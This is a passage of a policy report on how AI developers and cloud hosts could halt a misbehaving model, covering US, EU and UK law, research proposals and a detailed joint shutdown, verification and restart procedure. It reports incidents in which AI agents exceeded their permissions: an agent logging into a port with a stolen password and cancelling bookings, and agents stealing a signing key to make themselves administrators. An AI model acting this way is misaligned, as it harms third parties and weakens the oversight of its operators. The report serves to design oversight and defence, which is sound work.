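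The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic, not AWS, is therefore the provider of Claude on Bedrock. The Commission would send its request to Anthropic, which would have to ask AWS to carry it out, much as it did in June. The procedure also suits a considered decision better than an emergency, because the Commission can first evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider, and the Act sets no deadline in hours for a withdrawal.

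Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also promise to act on risks they find unacceptable, withdrawing the model if necessary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Amazon signed as the developer of its own models, so its signature does not commit AWS to halting Claude.

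California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but does not require anyone to halt a model. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also publish a plan for handling such incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the freight company's agent would not qualify on that ground.

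New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so a cloud provider that serves another firm's model has no duty under them to report what it sees, even when the developer cannot see it.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate such models, if the customer was buying enough computing power to train one. That provision would have covered a company such as CoreWeave, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

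Congress may override some of the state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that a later outline from Trahan would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. She has not yet published bill text that matches the outline.

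### The White House accord and the British proposals

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

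None of these steps requires a halt or an incident report. Standards for internal controls could include a tested shutdown procedure, and auditors could check whether it works. Google and SpaceX both host Claude, so their auditors could examine what each company would do if Anthropic asked it to stop running Claude. But Amazon and Microsoft, which also host Claude, are not among the six companies, and an audit of one company can easily miss a failure between two companies.

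British politicians have come closest to giving the host a duty to halt a model. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), proposed by a Labour MP, would let ministers take power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. The power would cover misuse as well as misbehaviour, because it would apply whether or not the AI system had acted autonomously.

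Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government, and take part in regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. Parliament would receive the minister's reasons within seven days. If officials closed a site or turned off its systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

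In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the campaign group ControlAI says it worked with Sobel on the proposal, which more than ten MPs from several parties support. The House of Commons had not considered it by early June. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

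The British government has preferred broader powers over suppliers. Its August amendments would let a senior minister order data centres and essential services to restrict their use of a supplier's products, or to disable equipment they had already installed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the minister could keep the supplier's name secret. Such an order might stop a British data centre from running a particular developer's model. But the amendments adapt rules that Britain used to remove Huawei's equipment from phone networks, which took years, so they are weak evidence that ministers could halt a model within hours.

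By early September, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 12 October, the AI minister told Parliament about a new specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government tabled another clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules will follow.

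Smith (2026) criticises that clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argues that it would let ministers inspect and sanction developers anywhere in the world, with very little scrutiny by Parliament. The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model. She also fears that more regulation would delay Britain's access to the best models.

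Despite these proposals, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. The committee also notes that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. This is a good reason to regulate hosts, since data centres in Britain are always within that jurisdiction. The same limit on jurisdiction is the main weakness of Sobel's amendment, because a British customer's requests may go to a data centre in Virginia.

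| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | Halt or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Large operators that offer the model to others, whether or not they trained it; not hosts that only rent out machines | Both |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developer | Both: incident reports, and withdrawal at the Commission's request |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that signed | Both: reports within 2 to 15 days, and withdrawal if necessary |
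| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer | Report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developer | Report |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Participating companies, including two hosts of Claude | Neither in the steps announced so far |
| Sobel's amendment | Proposed | Data centre operators | Both: a halt on a minister's order, then an incident report |
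| British government's August amendments | Proposed | Data centres and essential services | Restriction or removal of a supplier's product on a minister's order |

### Two research proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act's "graduated deployment-corrections framework" closely resembles the proposal by O'Brien and colleagues in *Deployment Corrections*. The paper grades the possible responses and borrows a four-stage procedure from cybersecurity. The developer first decides what would trigger each response and who may order it. It then monitors the model and analyses warnings, carries out the response, and finally repairs the fault and learns from the incident.

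They also recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain a permanent team for this work, and warn business customers that a model may be restricted or withdrawn. This warning matters a great deal to a company like the freight firm, which can build a fallback only if it knows it may need one.

The proposal assumes that whoever controls access can act on what the developer knows. On Bedrock, AWS controls access and sees the traffic, while Anthropic understands the model. The four stages still work there if the two companies divide them, but someone has to decide in advance who has the final say. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on common procedures, which would at least spare a developer from negotiating a different procedure with each cloud provider.

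Heim and colleagues argue that computing providers should have legal duties in four roles. As securers, they would protect weights and infrastructure from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would hold information about who uses large amounts of computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some properties of their work. As enforcers, they would restrict customers or workloads that broke the rules, for example by disabling a system that behaves uncontrollably, like a computer worm.

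The paper compares hosts with airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding, and with banks, which keep records and block illicit payments. Governments often regulate through such intermediaries because there are fewer of them and they already deal with everyone the government wants to reach. The comparison is weaker for misbehaving models because a host that rents out servers normally cannot read what a model writes, whereas a bank can read the payment it blocks.

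Heim and colleagues recognise this limit. They expect hosts to be able to tell, mostly from information they already have, whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work uses. That isn't enough to detect a misbehaving agent, so someone else would have to tell the enforcer about it.

The paper covers hosts that rent out hardware, but not services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, though it says the same roles could help there. The AI Kill Switch Act has almost the opposite scope, since it would cover AWS as the operator of Bedrock but not CoreWeave. A law with both scopes would cover the company that can withdraw one model and the company that can switch off the machines.

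Both proposals also depend on cooperation between countries. Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with weaker oversight if only a few governments take part, and that foreign customers may avoid American cloud providers if they expect those providers to report to the US government.

### Whether hosts should have a power of their own

Heim and colleagues mostly imagine hosts enforcing a government's rules. A more controversial idea is that a host should be able to halt a model on its own judgement, even if the developer objects and no official has ordered it.

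Supporters of giving a second company its own switch can point to the events of July 2026. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. A developer may also be slow to stop a model because it would lose revenue or has just told investors that the model is safe. The second company would not need to convince the people who made the original mistake.

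However, OpenAI was renting some services from a cloud provider at the time, and that provider isn't known to have noticed anything. Without a reason to halt the model, it would not have used a power to do so. Hosts can sometimes detect a problem first, as Alibaba did through its firewall, but they will more often depend on a victim or a security researcher to report it. Supporters can fairly reply that the port operator's evidence is useful only if it reaches someone who is allowed to act on it. If the developer ignores the evidence, the host may be the only other company that can stop the model.

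Commercial rivalry is a more serious objection. SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude and sell AI models of their own. A host could use a doubtful complaint to take a competitor offline during an important launch. Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have little effect on competition because the proposals would apply only to very large workloads. That reduces the burden on small companies but does not protect Anthropic, whose workloads are among the largest in the world. A law could require the host to publish its reasons and pay damages if it acted in bad faith, but bad faith is hard to prove, and customers might leave before a court decided.

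Even an honest host will sometimes be wrong. Google's mistaken suspension of Railway took about eight hours to undo, and a similar mistake with a popular model could interrupt hospitals and emergency services. A host's contract affects which mistakes it is likely to make, since AWS would lose little from a wrongful suspension while CoreWeave could lose a lot of money. A legal power to halt models would work better if it protected hosts that acted reasonably on evidence they had recorded, but not hosts that acted carelessly.

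A handful of companies own most of the computers that can run frontier models at scale, so letting them decide which models are too dangerous to run also risks concentrating power. They would gain influence over what everyone else can use, and officials might be tempted to press them privately instead of issuing an order that a court can review. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether officials applied such pressure, as it was when Amazon removed WikiLeaks.

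Hosts can already halt a model in practice. SpaceX could switch off Colossus now, and no statute written for the purpose sets out when it may do so or what it must do next. A law that set conditions for a halt might restrain hosts more than they are restrained now. It would also help a cautious host, which may now leave a dangerous model running because its contract forbids it to act.

The case for letting a cloud provider halt a model on its own initiative is strongest for managed services such as Bedrock, where AWS can single out one model and sometimes read the conversations. AWS also chose to offer the model to its customers, so it can reasonably be held responsible for it. A company that rents out bare servers knows much less about what runs on them and can do much more damage by mistake, so it should normally wait for a request from the developer or an order from the government.

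Several options fall between a full power to halt a model and no power at all. The mildest is a duty to pass on credible warnings. A host that received the port operator's evidence would have to send it to the developer and, if the developer didn't respond, to a regulator. This would place little burden on hosts and require no shutdown. It would also fill a gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place no duties on hosts. But it would do little to stop an agent that finishes its work before anyone at the regulator reads the warning.

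A host could also have the right to pause a model or an account for a few hours while it contacts the developer. The pause would end automatically unless the developer or a regulator agreed to extend it. Six hours would just have covered the time OpenAI took to begin stopping its agents on 19 July. The short limit reduces the harm from a mistaken pause and makes the power less useful to a host that competes with the developer, provided the host cannot keep renewing the pause on the same evidence.

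A third possibility is for a public authority to judge the evidence and issue orders that the host must follow, as in Sobel's amendment. This protects developers from their rivals, but it requires officials who are available at night and understand the evidence. Britain's new incident team might eventually be able to do this, and CISA might under Lieu's bill. Until such an authority exists, a short pause on a managed service, with immediate notice to the developer, is probably the best use of a host's ability to act first.

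## Writing and testing a joint halt procedure

A model's developer and the company hosting it can agree in advance who calls whom, who decides, and what they switch off. Without that agreement, a host with the right to pause the model for six hours could spend the first two working out how to reach the developer. No developer and cloud provider are known to have published such a procedure, so anyone who needs one has to assemble it from guidance written mostly for single companies.

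### What companies have adopted so far

The most settled guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the final version of a manual from NIST, the American government's standards agency. It is voluntary and covers computer security incidents of all kinds, so it has useful advice on cloud providers but very little on AI models. NIST and CAISI plan to add recommendations for attacks on AI systems and for harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. Raunak and Cihon presented these plans at a workshop in May, in *AI Incident Management* (2026), when the work was only starting.

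OpenAI published a revised response plan in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, but only part of it was in operation. OpenAI's monitors already paged staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and those staff could end an experiment. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels, its rules on who decides what, and a tool to halt every evaluation of a given kind. The plan is for OpenAI's own teams and gives cloud providers no role.

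The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has had an agreement since March 2025 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not cover orders to stop a model. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the developer as leader of the response, possibly with help from lawyers, consultants and government agencies, but does not list the company that owns the computers among those helpers.

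Other groups have published frameworks, including the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026). But *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, says that playbooks giving each company in the supply chain its own role still need to be developed. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for AI systems that have escaped human control, and notes that very little existing work covers what to do after an escape.

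### List the copies and the people to call

The procedure begins with a list of every running copy of the model and every place that stores its weights. Each entry should include the digital fingerprint of the weights, the names of all products that use them, the host and region, the endpoints, and the people who can start a copy or decrypt the files. The list should also include test versions and models derived from the same weights. OpenAI's last running checkpoint in July was one that nobody had counted.

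The developer can keep one complete list of the machines that hold the model's weights, or each company can keep a list of its own machines. A complete list is much faster to use, but a thief who obtained it would know where to find every copy of the weights. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to keep the complete list, both online and offline, and for each host to keep only the entries for its own machines.

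NIST recommends inventories that update automatically, because a list kept by hand soon goes out of date. Even an automatic list can miss a copy of the model that someone started outside the usual system. The host's bill is a good check on the list. If the list shows 900 servers and the host is charging for 940, someone has to find out what is running on the other 40.

Each company then names a contact who will answer at any hour. A duty desk is safer than a named engineer, who knows the system well but is sometimes unavailable and may change jobs. The desk's staff need to be able to carry out the lighter halts themselves, since otherwise they may only be able to open a ticket, and they need a rota of senior people to call for the rest. The companies can test this with an unannounced call at three in the morning. The test fails if nobody answers or if the person who answers has no access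 to the controls.

Outsiders need a separate way to report problems, since the port operator will not have the private number. NIST advises organisations to take outside reports seriously, and gives the example of a caller who claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs. In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels day and night for reports of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). A port operator reporting stolen passwords would need an equally well-staffed channel, and might not know that its problem could involve a jailbreak.

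### Agree on how serious it is

After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It is still an early draft, not an agreed standard.

Assessors score a bypass on four questions and add up the results:

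- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the bypass gets CJS-0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

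Assessors may set a higher level than the total indicates, for example because no quick repair exists, but they may not set a lower one. This rule would be valuable between two companies with different interests, because either could raise the level and neither could persuade the other to lower it to protect a product launch.

The scale does not fit misbehaviour well. The freight company's agent used a stranger's password without anyone tricking it into doing so, so two of the four questions do not apply. Developers and hosts need a second scale for models that cause harm unprompted.

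They could base the scale on harm or on behaviour. A harm-based scale is easy to explain to customers and regulators, but it delays action until something has gone wrong. OpenAI plans to use behaviour, and its proposed triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, forbidden coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The freight company's agent would have set off the last of these when it logged in to the port, before it cancelled anything. A behaviour-based scale causes more false alarms, though, because an agent may have permission that the monitor doesn't know about.

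The developer and the host can test whichever scale they choose by separately grading the same ten past incidents. If one company gives an incident the lowest level and the other gives it the highest, they will have the same disagreement during a real emergency, with less time to settle it.

### Decide who may order each halt

NIST advises organisations to state in their policies which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. It also suggests they consider authorising a cloud provider to contain some incidents automatically on their behalf, such as large floods of hostile traffic. A developer could give its host similar permission to halt a misbehaving model. Even a restrictive contract may allow this. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it suspend service at OpenAI's request, so a standing written request that took effect under stated conditions might be enough, though lawyers would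 have to check.

The developer and the host can let either company stop the model, require both to agree, or let the host pause it for a fixed period while someone reviews the evidence. An invented example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the companies face 100 real dangers and 1,000 false alarms. Acting alone, the developer would stop the model for 80 of the real dangers and 50 of the false alarms. The host has less information, so it would stop the model for 50 of the real dangers and 100 of the false alarms. The companies judge independently, and a needless halt lasts 24 hours unless a rule ends it sooner.

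| Rule | Real dangers stopped | Real dangers missed | Needless halts | Needless downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either may stop the model | 90 | 10 | 145 | 3,480 hours |
| Both must agree | 40 | 60 | 5 | 120 hours |
| The developer may stop it; the host may pause it for six hours | 90, but 10 of these only for six hours unless someone extends the pause | 10 | 145, of which 95 last six hours | 1,770 hours |

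Requiring both companies to agree nearly eliminates needless halts but misses most of the real dangers. Letting either company act catches 90 of them but causes a lot of needless downtime. The six-hour pause initially catches the same 90 with about half as much needless downtime. It is weakest in the ten cases that only the host recognises, because the model restarts while still dangerous if the reviewers can't decide in time. The procedure should therefore require waking a senior person at each company well before the pause ends.

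Real companies would not judge independently, because they would often be looking at the same email from the port operator. If the host recognised only dangers that the developer also recognised, letting either company halt the model would stop 80 real dangers, the same number the developer would stop alone. Requiring both to agree would stop 50. A second switch helps most when the host has its own evidence, such as a firewall alert.

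The companies also have to decide what happens when one of them does not answer. If both must agree to a halt, the model keeps running. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. A joint procedure could treat 15 minutes without a reply as consent to a halt that is easy to reverse.

A good way to divide authority is by how easily each action can be reversed. Unblocking an account takes moments, but nobody can bring back deleted weights. The table shows one possible arrangement.

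| Evidence | Halt | Who may order it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Odd behaviour on one account, with no sign of harm | Throttle the account or disable a feature | Serving operator |
| An agent has entered a system without permission | Block the account | Serving operator |
| The same behaviour at two unconnected customers, or an attempt to evade monitoring | Revoke the version | Developer, at every host; a host, on its own machines for six hours |
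| Serious harm in progress, or interference with a shutdown | Stop the running jobs and lock the weights | Developer, at every host; a host may stop jobs on its own machines for six hours |
| A continuing risk that someone will steal or restart the weights | Delete the weights, after saving evidence | Nobody; developer and host must agree |

If the duty officer still calls three managers before blocking an account, the division of authority has failed. This usually means the company has formally authorized people to act but has not promised to support them if they turn out to be wrong.

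### Check the order, carry it out and confirm it

An order to halt should name the weights, the products that use them, the regions it covers, the kind of halt and how long it lasts. It also needs a timestamp and a serial number, so that nobody can cause a second shutdown by resending an old order.

The host can check the order by calling the developer back on the number it has on file. This is simple, works when computers are down, and defeats an impostor who convincingly imitates an executive's voice, unless the impostor also controls the phone line. A digital signature is faster and harder to forge, but the signing key may be on the systems that have failed or that the agent has entered. OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in July and used it to make themselves administrators, so a misbehaving model could conceivably sign an order too, though it would have more reason to cancel a halt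 than to request one.

Companies should keep the signing key on separate hardware and use the callback as a backup. They should also demand more proof for a restart than for a short pause, because a false pause order interrupts service for a few hours, while a false restart order could put a dangerous model back into operation. The check is too weak if a tester posing as the developer gets a model shut down, and too strict if a genuine order waits an hour for a second signature.

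Before stopping any copies, the developer turns off failover for that version and alerts the other hosts. The serving operator then refuses new requests and ends the running jobs, either letting requests in progress finish or cutting them off. Letting them finish avoids half-completed work, such as a payment that an agent has made but not yet recorded. If an agent is breaking into a port, cutting them off is better, because each reply may contain the next instruction. The port operator should change the stolen password at the same time, since the freight company's program could use that password with another model.

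Investigators who want to watch how the agent behaves can usually do so more safely by stopping it and replaying the saved conversation to a separate copy, with only an imitation port to attack, than by letting the live agent continue. NIST notes that security teams sometimes steer an attacker into a closed environment to watch them, but it warns that any delay in stopping the attacker can be dangerous and advises teams to consult their lawyers first.

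The company that carried out the halt has the best tools for confirming it but has an interest in announcing success, so someone else should check. On a managed service, the developer can send test requests while the host checks whether the processors are idle. Refused requests show that customers can't reach the model, and idle processors show that it has stopped any work it had already started. The port operator can add a third check by watching for new logins.

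Confirming a halt requires testing every combination of endpoint and region through which customers can reach the model, because a quick sample can miss one that is still open. If one of 40 combinations is still open, testing ten at random has only a 25 per cent chance of finding it. Testing all 40 takes 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, or much less with a script prepared beforehand.

### Save the evidence and tell people

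Shutting a machine down erases its memory, so investigators want to copy the memory first, but this gives the agent more time to do harm. On rented servers, the host or developer can often avoid this tradeoff by cutting the machine's network connection, copying the memory, and then shutting the machine down. If that would take too long, stopping the harm comes first. OpenAI kept the storage when it took its compromised internal service offline on 5 July.

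The companies should save prompts, outputs, control plane records, network records and a locked copy of the weights. NIST advises responders to also record their own actions and to preserve the integrity and origin of all their records. The companies can do this by exchanging fingerprints of every file they save. This prevents either company from changing its logs unnoticed, without requiring it to hand over customers' conversations before a lawyer has approved it.

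Automatic deletion can easily destroy evidence. If a host keeps prompts for 30 days and the investigation starts on day 25, someone has to suspend deletion almost at once. If a customer has zero data retention, the customer's own logs may be the only evidence left, so the request to preserve them should go out with the order to halt.

The other hosts need to hear about a halt first, because they may be running the same weights. Customers come next, then affected outsiders who don't already know, and then regulators, within whatever deadlines the law sets. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports. An early notice can avoid this by leaving out the cause. It needs to include only what has stopped and since when, whether customers should switch to another model, and when the next message will come.

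Waiting for a fuller account before explaining a halt avoids warning the attacker in a case of misuse, but customers left without an explanation will assume there is an ordinary outage and tell their programs to keep trying. Other developers may also need a warning if their models could share the fault. Nvidia plans to use its security bulletins to warn them in severe cases, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Hosts need to be notified of a halt before the press.

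### Agree on a restart

In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) points out that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan sets out what to do with the system during the investigation. For the freight company, it might mean using an older model that can look up sailings but not change bookings.

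There are good reasons to require both companies to agree to a restart, even though one may have been enough to stop the model. The developer knows whether it has repaired the fault, and the host knows whether the repaired version is installed on its machines. But a host with a rival model could withhold its agreement for months. The procedure should therefore limit objections to a written list of conditions, set a deadline for raising objections, and name an outside expert to settle disputes.

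Since the July attack, OpenAI has approved restarts one workload at a time, with limits on the environment, network access and prompts, as well as monitoring and review. It did not automatically approve even its lower-risk hacking tests. Separate approvals take longer than a single decision covering every workload, but they prevent people from using a harmless workload to justify restarting a dangerous one. NIST similarly advises checking that responders have fixed the cause before a system returns to use, and monitoring it closely afterwards.

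After a restart, the companies should halt the model again if the fingerprint of the running weights differs from the one they approved, or if the old behaviour reappears in the first small share of traffic. Both signs are easy to check, and the companies should act on either one without debating severity again.

### How long the whole procedure takes

Time to halt is the sum of six stages:

time to halt = detection + attribution + contact + decision + execution + verification

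Detection lasts from the first harmful action until somebody notices it. Attribution ends when somebody knows which account, model version and host are involved. Contact ends when that person reaches someone who can act, and decision ends when the person contacted gives an order. Execution ends when the last copy stops, and verification ends when someone confirms that all copies have stopped.

The figures below are invented. In both columns, the freight company's agent breaks into the port and a host has to stop the model. In the second, the developer and the host have already agreed on contacts and authority, and they share a list that helps them trace the agent.

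| Stage | No agreement | Agreement in place |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Attribution | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Contact | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision | 90 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Execution | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Verification | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time to halt | 240 minutes | 80 minutes |

The agreement saves 160 minutes without any better technology, and nearly half of that comes from a quicker decision. If the agent cancels a booking every two minutes, the agreement reduces the number cancelled before the model stops from about 110 to 30. Verification doesn't add to the damage if the halt worked, but if the halt failed, the agent has had another 20 minutes before anyone finds out.

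Detection, execution and verification still take 45 minutes, however well the companies cooperate. Detection can also take far longer than ten minutes. If nobody noticed the agent for three days, the same agreement would reduce the time to halt by less than 4 per cent. A company whose monitoring is that poor should spend its money on better monitoring first.

Some stages can overlap. For example, the host can block the freight company's account while the developer is still working out whether the fault is in the weights. The companies should record when each stage starts and ends, and measure the total time from the start of the first stage to the end of the last one to finish. Adding up the stages' lengths would count the overlapping minutes twice.

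A halt across several hosts takes as long as the slowest of them. Suppose each of three hosts finishes within 80 minutes nine times out of ten. If their delays are unrelated, all three will finish within 80 minutes only about 73 per cent of the time. An average across hosts would not show this, so a developer should report how long the last host took to finish.

The measured time to halt a model depends on when timing starts. In July, OpenAI's first stop came less than six hours after an alert but more than eight days after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. OpenAI aims for its new monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a real problem, so up to an hour can pass before the halt begins, and that applies only to activity the monitor recognises.

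### A drill and the records to keep

Talking through an imaginary incident is the cheapest way to practise. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing sessions, according to Brennen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular sessions with AI companies, computing providers and government agencies. Participants will discover if two managers each expect the other to decide, but they can't discover by talking that a password has expired or that a program restarts copies of the model someone has just stopped.

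For that, the companies need to stop something real. They can place a harmless test model on each host, give it a fingerprint of its own, and let it "attack" an imitation port. The organiser starts the drill at an inconvenient hour, without warning the staff on duty, and adds some complications:

- The first report comes from someone playing the port operator, through the public channel.
- The developer's first contact does not answer.
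- An impostor sends a false order to halt a different model.
- One copy of the test model is missing from the list.

The drill ends when someone from the other company confirms that every copy has stopped, including the missing one. The two companies then practise a restart that one of them objects to.

A small test model puts little strain on the controls, so the companies should occasionally practise on a large one. They could do this safely when a large model is due for retirement, because customers already know the date and have had months to move. The developer and its hosts can use the emergency procedure to withdraw the model and measure how long it takes to remove the last copy.

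A procedure that works in ten out of ten drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This calculation assumes that the drills resemble real incidents. The companies will learn more from a drill that goes wrong, provided people are willing to explain their mistakes. For this reason, *Frontier Safety Policies* recommends reviews that do not assign blame.

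Six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, who may soon be able to check all this. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have also set January dates for board reviews. An auditor should ask both the developer and the host for the records below and compare them.

| Record | Sign of a problem |
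|---|---|
| The list of copies and weight stores, with the host's bill for the same day | Machines that the list does not explain |
| Results of unannounced calls to the duty desks | No answer, or an answer from someone who cannot act |
| Severity levels that each company separately gave the same past cases | Large differences that nobody has resolved |
| The table of who may order each halt, with the hosting contract | A named person who has left, or a power that the contract forbids |
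| Orders received, including false ones from drills | A false order that worked, or a genuine one that waited too long |
| Start and end times for all six stages, for every drill and real halt | Totals only, or no record of failures |
| Test requests and processor records from after each halt | Evidence only from the company that carried it out |
| Fingerprints of saved logs and weights | Files that no longer match, or gaps around the time of the incident |
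| Restart approvals | A missing signature, or a running version that nobody approved |
| Reviews after each drill, with dates for repairs | The same fault in the next drill |

The auditor should also ask for alerts that did not lead to a halt, with the name of the person who decided and the reason. An auditor who reviewed only completed halts would have missed the decision at OpenAI on 27 June to let the test run continue.
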